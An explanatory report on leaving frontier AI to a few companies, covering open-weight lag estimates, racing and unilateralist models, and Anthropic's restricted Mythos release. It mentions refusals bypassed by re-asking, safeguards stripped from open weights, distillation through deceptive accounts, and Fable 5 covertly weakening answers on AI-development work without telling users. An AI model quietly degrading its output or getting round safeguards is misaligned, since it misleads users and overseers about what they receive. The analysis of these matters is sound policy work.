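# Leaving powerful AI to a few trusted companies: effects on safety, social peace and competition

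## What does it mean to leave powerful AI to a few companies, and how close are we to that?

Leaving powerful AI to a few trusted companies means that a handful of developers train the most capable models and decide who may use them, for which purposes, and when to withdraw them. A government might choose these companies, for instance by licensing them, or the public might tolerate their position because they seem responsible. Supporters argue that some models will be able to help a single person cause a catastrophe, so each additional company or individual that controls one raises the chance that someone careless or malicious will have one. Opponents argue that the companies could abuse their position, shut out rivals and hold power that nobody voted for.

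A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a frontier company is one that trains such models. Misuse is when outsiders use a model to cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Abuse of power is when the people who control a model use it to gain or exercise power illegitimately. Leaving powerful AI to a few trusted companies is meant to reduce misuse, but it may increase abuse of power.

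A "trusted" company here means one with integrity, which keeps its public commitments on safety and on its own use of its models even when it loses money, market share or political favour by doing so. Good intentions are not enough, nor are promises that commercial pressure has not yet tested. Social peace means the absence of violent conflict within a society, together with broad acceptance of its rules and institutions. The definition includes acceptance because a country can be free of riots while most of its people think that those in charge have no right to govern.

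### Four kinds of concentration

"Concentration" in AI can refer to at least four things, and each can occur without the others:

- Training: how many organisations are able to produce a frontier model.
- Compute: who owns the chips and processing time that training and running a model require.
- Access: who may use the finished model.
- Rules of use: who decides what users may do with it, and who can change or end their access.

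Amazon shows that control over computing, model development, access and rules can be separate. It rents out computing on an enormous scale, yet it closed its advanced AI lab in July 2026. On 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, his newsletter and podcast on AI research, called it the best American open-weight model in a while. Access to Ergo is wide, but Amazon still sets rules for it through an acceptable-use policy and a revenue-sharing licence, although it has little means of checking what people do with private copies.

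Governments can set the rules for powerful AI without training any models themselves. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls, which lasted 18 days, on Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The order covered all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

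In the full version of the proposal, the same few companies train powerful AI, control who can use it and make the rules. A milder version restricts only the most dangerous abilities, or restricts access only for the first months after a new model is released. Most of what companies and governments did in 2026 resembles the milder version.

### Models on a company's servers and models anyone can download

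A company's ability to enforce limits on access to a model depends on where the model runs. A served model stays on its owner's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The owner sees the requests and answers, and can run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests), ban users, repair broken safeguards or switch the model off. For example, when Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, was released in June, an older and weaker model answered instead if a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry triggered the safeguards.

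None of this works on an open-weight model once people have their own copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on, and run them on private machines where no one can monitor them. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Undoing it may not even be necessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

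A company that serves a model only to customers it approves can therefore publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it cannot restrict access to the model again.

Many users want open weights for these same features. AISI lists as benefits private hosting with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to specific tasks, some kinds of safety research, and a stable model that the provider cannot change or discontinue. A business that relied on Fable in June did not have that stability. The access that lets the owner of a served model watch for misuse also lets it watch its customers, so the same access gives served models their safety advantage and causes the worry about private power.

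Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its company only offers access to it and does not release the weights. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and requires only ordinary access. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese labs that used deceptive accounts to collect answers from American models, trained on them, and released the results as open-weight models. Such copies gain at least some of the original's abilities but do not reliably inherit its safeguards.

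### Who trains the leading models in late 2026

On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by an independent testing company, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

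Other tests put the same names at the top, but in a different order. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that these two models also lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. The previous generation split the same way. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software.

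The number of frontier companies depends on how loosely one reads "near" in the definition. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and saw no concentration problem for now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six companies in the top tier that month: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its ranking uses Arena ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two answers. By the usual Elo formula, Anthropic's 1,503 points against DeepSeek's 1,424 would mean that people prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. That edge is modest, but the ratings measure what users like in everyday exchanges, and a model can please most users while being far behind at finding software flaws.

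A reasonable list for late 2026 is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta close enough to include. xAI is doubtful because Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, scored slightly below several open-weight Chinese models on Epoch's index, though within the margin of error. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind, mostly with open-weight models.

The leading AI model changes often, though Baasch's other argument, that the labs' models leapfrog each other every week, is an exaggeration. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which typically led for about seven weeks each. Some of them really led for longer, because the count treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

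The turnover also includes cases where a company replaced its own leading model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini, and together the two models kept OpenAI in front for more than six months. Of the six longest leads since GPT-4's release, five belong to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. The turnover is therefore good evidence that no model stays ahead for long, but much weaker evidence that the field is open to newcomers.

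Established companies can fall behind and recover. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index, and Meta had just passed all of Google's models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By mid-November, Google had risen to third.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A few companies can control access to dangerous abilities if open-weight models trail the frontier by several years, but not if they catch up within weeks, however responsible the companies are. The usual measure of this lag, which Lambert explains, is how long ago a closed model first reached the score of a new open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this type. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave a different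 sort of figure in testimony that Just Security reports.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Meserole, via Just Security, 2026 | Foreign and US models | 4–6 months |
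| Lambert, December 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4–6 months |
| Lambert, December 2026 | US open-weight and closed models, general ability | 8–9 months; about 6 for Ergo |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI's figures for 2025 were 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

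However, the gap between open-weight models and closed models released up to February 2026 had narrowed. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute would not predict whether open-weight developers could match them. In late October, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level. If he is right, open-weight developers took about six months to catch up with Mythos, which fits Epoch's October figure.

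Meserole claimed that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped to cut the lead. Some foreign models are closed, so the figure does not strictly measure the lag for open weights, although the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the two gaps are now similar. I would rely on the number more than the explanation, since the Forum's members want to stop distillation and have an interest in stressing its effects.

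Lambert's own figures have varied. In June the Stimson Center quoted him as putting open models 6 to 9 months behind closed ones, and in December he gave separate figures for Chinese and American developers. Even the figure for Ergo is uncertain. He apparently took GPT-5.5 as the model Ergo had matched, and Epoch dates that release to 23 April, which would make the lag a little over seven months. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already warned that a single "distance" does not show which abilities open models have and which they lack.

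The choice of test probably matters more than any of this. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, more easily than to private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October with harder and mostly private tests, the gap between the best closed and best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. With that correction, Epoch's four-month gap in general ability would be nearer to eight months. The post also says that outside hosting services sometimes run open models badly, which overstates the gap by making those models look weaker than they are.

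The lag seems to be four to nine months, and the best single guess for hacking is about six months. A company that restricts a dangerous model can therefore expect to delay wide access to similar abilities by months, as long as others keep publishing weights.

### Concentration by cost and concentration by policy

Few companies train frontier models, mainly because few can afford the chips, the skilled people and the repeated attempts. In November Lambert described start-ups that could not get enough chips to run open models because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. No official chose this outcome, though American export rules on advanced chips are the large exception, since they are meant to hold back Chinese developers.

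The leading models are on general sale, and limits on access have been deliberate. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small trusted group at the US government's request. A June executive order added a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects that restricting access routinely lets a few companies and agencies decide who can use AI.

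The two causes, policy and cost, call for different remedies. A government can lift an access restriction in a day, as the end of the June export controls showed, but repealing a rule does not give a newcomer the chips and staff to train a frontier model. Policy also affects fewer models than cost does. The White House review covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Owners can still monitor and withdraw closed models, but nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

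## Why might fewer AI developers mean less risk of catastrophe?

The case for having few AI developers starts from the possibility that some inventions are so destructive and so easy to use that a society could not survive giving them to everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. No government could have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass, and sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities.

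Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation, Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

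Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the scenarios it describes more likely and warns against relying too much on governance. A vulnerability can also close once people can afford protection against the new weapon. Restriction can therefore help even if it causes a delay of only a few months while others keep publishing model weights, as long as defenders use the time.

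### Each holder is another chance of disaster

Suppose n companies or people have a dangerous ability, and each has the same probability p of causing a disaster with it over some period, such as ten years. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody causes a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table uses p = 1%. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for any AI company. "Shared" risk comes from a common cause that affects all the holders or none of them, such as a flaw in a safety method they all use.

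| Holders | Independent risks | Half of each holder's risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 1% |

If the risks from different holders of powerful AI are perfectly correlated, 300 holders are no more dangerous than three. Independence is a fair assumption for misuse, because one extremist's decision to attack depends little on another's, although a first attack may inspire imitators. It is a poor assumption for accidents if developers train similar systems with similar methods. The counting argument is therefore a much stronger reason to keep dangerous abilities from the public than to have three frontier companies instead of six.

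Open-weight models can have so many holders that even a tiny chance of each one causing a catastrophe is alarming. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

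Small reductions in the number of holders do not help much. Even halving it, from 300 to 150, lowers the risk in the independent case only from 95% to 78%. Similarly, Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people motivated to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future weapon. A policy that relies on limiting the number of holders therefore has to keep a dangerous ability from nearly everyone.

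The best objection is that the risk per company (p) does not stay the same when the number of companies (n) changes. One reason is that some companies are riskier than others. Three companies with a 1% risk each and a fourth with a 20% risk have a combined risk of about 22%, nearly all of it from the fourth. Excluding the fourth would reduce the risk far more than excluding any of the others, so which companies have powerful AI can matter more than how many do.

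Concentration can also make each failure larger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that essential institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure may fail together. With three suppliers, one faulty model could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries at once. The formula omits this effect because it counts disasters without regard to their size.

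### One optimist is enough

Well-meaning developers can also cause a disaster if any one of them can release something dangerous and they disagree about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is above zero, which becomes more likely as the group grows because the highest estimate tends to rise. This is the unilateralist's curse. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

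The counting formula also gives the probability that at least one person acts wrongly, where p is now one person's chance of misjudging the action. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it defeats the caution of all the others, and nobody can take the release back. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this kind of decision with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Austin thought that a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

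People who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, a sole possible actor should act on any positive estimate, but each of two should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse therefore does not affect everyone who can act alone. To make this correction, each developer must know roughly how many others could act and apply a stricter standard even when a release would be profitable. I expect companies in fierce competition to do little of this.

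A stronger objection is that a single decision-maker also makes mistakes, which nobody else can then correct. The next table uses the same model to show how much this matters. It gives the chances of error for five developers with independent judgement, when a release has a true value of −1 (harmful) or +1 (beneficial).

| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release never happens |
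|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer for all | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |

Giving the decision to one developer prevents many harmful releases, but it also blocks many good ones. A majority vote prevents even more harmful releases and blocks few beneficial ones. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If people are right more often than not and make independent errors, their combined judgement improves as the group grows. The vote loses much of this advantage if all five developers rely on the same misleading test. Still, the unilateralist's curse is a better argument for deciding together than for limiting the decision to a few people.

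Unilateral action has also done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the general objection in its title. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accept that more conformity could make things worse where institutions already suppress dissent. This matters for AI because an employee who exposes a company's unsafe model is also acting unilaterally.

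### Rivals have a reason to cut corners

The number of developers may also affect how carefully each one works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

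Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

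- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. The loss is ε/n.

These two amounts are equal at s = µ/(en), where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If e and µ are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams, but only to 60% for five.

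Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in this example. If teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Fewer teams are generally safer, but more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risk and are less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five.

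The older model's result that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge has not held up well. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, replaces two of that model's extreme assumptions, that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In its model, public knowledge is worse only when a small lead nearly decides the race. When small leads matter less, openness often helps, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The losers' systems add to the danger, since developers who are behind tend to cut more corners.

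The result about the number of firms has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

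Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race quantitatively. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and all the labs share the danger.

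| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, since the 75% for three labs is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fitted the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. Comparing the rows is more informative. Gan assumes that the danger from the whole industry at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from faster racing.

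In the model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the running total of danger, by at least 0.050 in a two-lab race, 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule, the threshold is only 0.0025 because no lab loses its place in the race by slowing down.

The best objection to using the racing argument for concentration is that, in the same table, binding all three labs to the same speed lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, while going from three labs to two lowers it by 22. When Gan instead starts from a 25% risk for three racing labs, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%. Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less, to 57% in the main case, because its two rivals slow down only partly.

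Even two companies may race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both race if the danger of getting ahead of safety knowledge is low, but they can restrain each other without government intervention if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, which is a reason for more openness about what companies have built.

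In other models, fear of catastrophe does less to restrain companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which rivals deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that premature release becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike, though competition can also make firms wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. None of these models settles how real companies will behave. Together they give decent support to the idea that more companies racing means more risk, but much weaker support to the idea that a race among a few is safe.

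Gan's model also implies, awkwardly for supporters of restriction, that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. More importantly, the model covers only catastrophes caused by technical failure or loss of control, not those caused by terrorists using the published findings. Openness can reduce the danger from racing while increasing the danger from misuse, and the case for few developers depends partly on which is greater.

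### Fewer places to inspect, and richer ones to rob

A regulator can check three companies more thoroughly than three hundred. Bostrom recommends a similar approach for biology, in which governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers that sell it as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Customers would still get their DNA, but dangerous orders would pass through a few places where someone could stop them. Similarly, a frontier AI company that serves a model from its own computers could stop dangerous requests.

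Having few developers also makes it practical to screen their staff. While a new technology still requires specialised equipment, only staff at certain laboratories can misuse it. Bostrom suggests that closer checks on applicants could meaningfully lower the risk during this period. The checks lose their value once the technology becomes easy enough for anyone to use.

However, concentrating AI development also gives thieves a better target. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the closely guarded US government programme that built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have built its own bomb within another year or two without them, so better secrecy would have extended the American lead only briefly.

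If thieves have a 1% chance of success at each of 30 sites, the counting formula gives a 26% chance of at least one theft. With only three sites, the chance at each would have to be nearly 10% to produce the same overall risk. More valuable sites attract more capable thieves, but the companies can also spend more on guarding each one, so concentration probably reduces the risk of theft as long as security improves with the value of the sites. It helps less against distillation, for which a rival needs only a customer account.

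Concentration also reduces the number of people who can notice mistakes, which is the harder problem for oversight. If only one company can run a model, it may miss a flaw that outside researchers would have found, and so may a regulator that depends on the company for access and expertise. The company could give independent testers full access while denying it to the public, but somebody must make sure that it does, especially when the testers' findings would delay a profitable release.

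### Why the few need not be private companies

All four arguments concern how many people hold a dangerous ability and what they do with it. They don't depend on the holders being private companies, because a government laboratory, an international body or a group of licensed firms could keep the number just as small.

The arguments also do not justify restricting every powerful model. According to openparliament.ca, AI safety advocate Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the open spread of models that might help someone make a bioweapon could leave the world unstable. He also said that developers should open-source every model that does not carry such risks. A company could follow that advice by restricting help with pathogens while keeping translation and ordinary programming open.

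Competition for commercial gain is a reason to doubt private companies in particular. In Gan's main case, three labs would face a 75% risk of catastrophe if they competed for the commercial prize, and 12% if they did not have to. Limiting powerful AI to a few private companies would keep dangerous abilities from the public, but those companies would still compete with each other unless a common rule restrained the competition. A single non-commercial project would avoid domestic competition, though Hadshar and Davidson raise other problems in their comparison of one project with several.

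Bostrom proposes far more effective policing and global governance, which are mainly tasks for states, and he says almost nothing about their downsides. He also describes a second kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive technology. Keeping AI from the public could replace the risk of public misuse with this second kind, including the danger that those who control AI abuse their power.

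In their work on the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which three parties could carry out a plan and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. They suggest it might be morally better to let everyone affected vote. Similarly, three AI companies could follow majority rule among themselves and still leave the millions of people affected without a say.

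## What happened when Anthropic kept its strongest model for chosen partners?

The clearest real test of restricting access to a powerful model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

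Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning that every rival was also pursuing, so Anthropic could offer its partners a head start at most. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

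### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's web page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven launch partners. Three are large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

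Mythos cost $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is text about as long as a short word). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which would cover much of the partners' early use. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

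Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to protect the most people with few licences, but it favours large organisations and their suppliers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had them, which is at most one for every thousand that will probably need them. Neither announcement mentions a way to appeal against a refusal.

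Anthropic's choice of partners also affected competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained a tool that smaller rivals could not buy. Anthropic had good reasons to include them because both protect many customers, but a private company made the decision and the firms it left out had no say. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that one private company now held powerful attacks on almost all well-known software. Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, added that thieves now had a much stronger incentive to steal the model.

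### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the first weeks. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

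Outsiders cannot check the 10,000 figure, because Anthropic withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers. The figure also measures work done rather than attacks prevented. The figures for open-source software are more informative. Anthropic used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms then checked a sample of the results.

| Flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, by 22 May | Number |
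|---|---|
| Mythos's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62%) |

Mythos seldom invented a flaw but often exaggerated how serious it was. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source software, but it knew of only 75 repairs. A repair took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

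Anthropic expected maintainers to repair many more flaws within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and noted that some fix flaws without announcing it. But by 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, or 12%, compared with 14% in May. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the November figure includes less serious flaws, which maintainers may reasonably postpone.

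Other people were finding the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. At that point Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings. If friendly researchers could find these flaws independently, so could criminals, and until Anthropic reported a flaw, software users were no safer than if Anthropic had never found it.

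### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

Two days after the announcement, some security researchers were arguing that Mythos was less special than it looked. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the pieces of code that contained the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted the best-known flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD.

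The same tests also showed the small models' limits. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. When Fort gave six models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, only one consistently identified it as safe. A tool that raises so many false alarms would overwhelm the maintainers who were already asking for fewer reports.

The main objection is that Fort showed the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep reported that no model found the flaw when given the entire file, and none found it reliably when given only the faulty function. The models succeeded reliably only when given a precise description of the flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, then built a simple program that scans whole codebases, and reported in *System Over Model* that the program had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using a very small model. Both companies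 sell security tools, and AISLE in particular competes with what Anthropic offered its partners.

Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Mythos got around a size limit in FreeBSD by splitting its attack into 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches that Fort considered plausible but did not test.

The best independent evidence comes from AISI's tests on simulated company networks. In May a newer version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In AISI's later tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 on the first network.

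The sceptics are probably right that an expert with cheap models and a good search program could have found many of the same flaws. Mythos was faster and worked at a larger scale, since it could search large amounts of code and build attacks with little human help. Restricting it therefore held back attackers without that expertise much more than it held back well-staffed criminal groups and foreign intelligence services.

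### The public version and its hidden limits

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Anthropic may have made quick progress or lowered its standard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. Outsiders had no good way to rule out a commercial motive, though the timing does not prove one.

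When an older model took over a risky request, the user saw a notice. But if Fable's safeguards detected work on frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, they weakened the answer by design, without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests.

The Stimson Center describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. However, the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), lists distillation among the subjects where users would see the intervention. The hidden limits applied to AI development and worked by altering the user's request, the model's internal signals or a small part of its parameters. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

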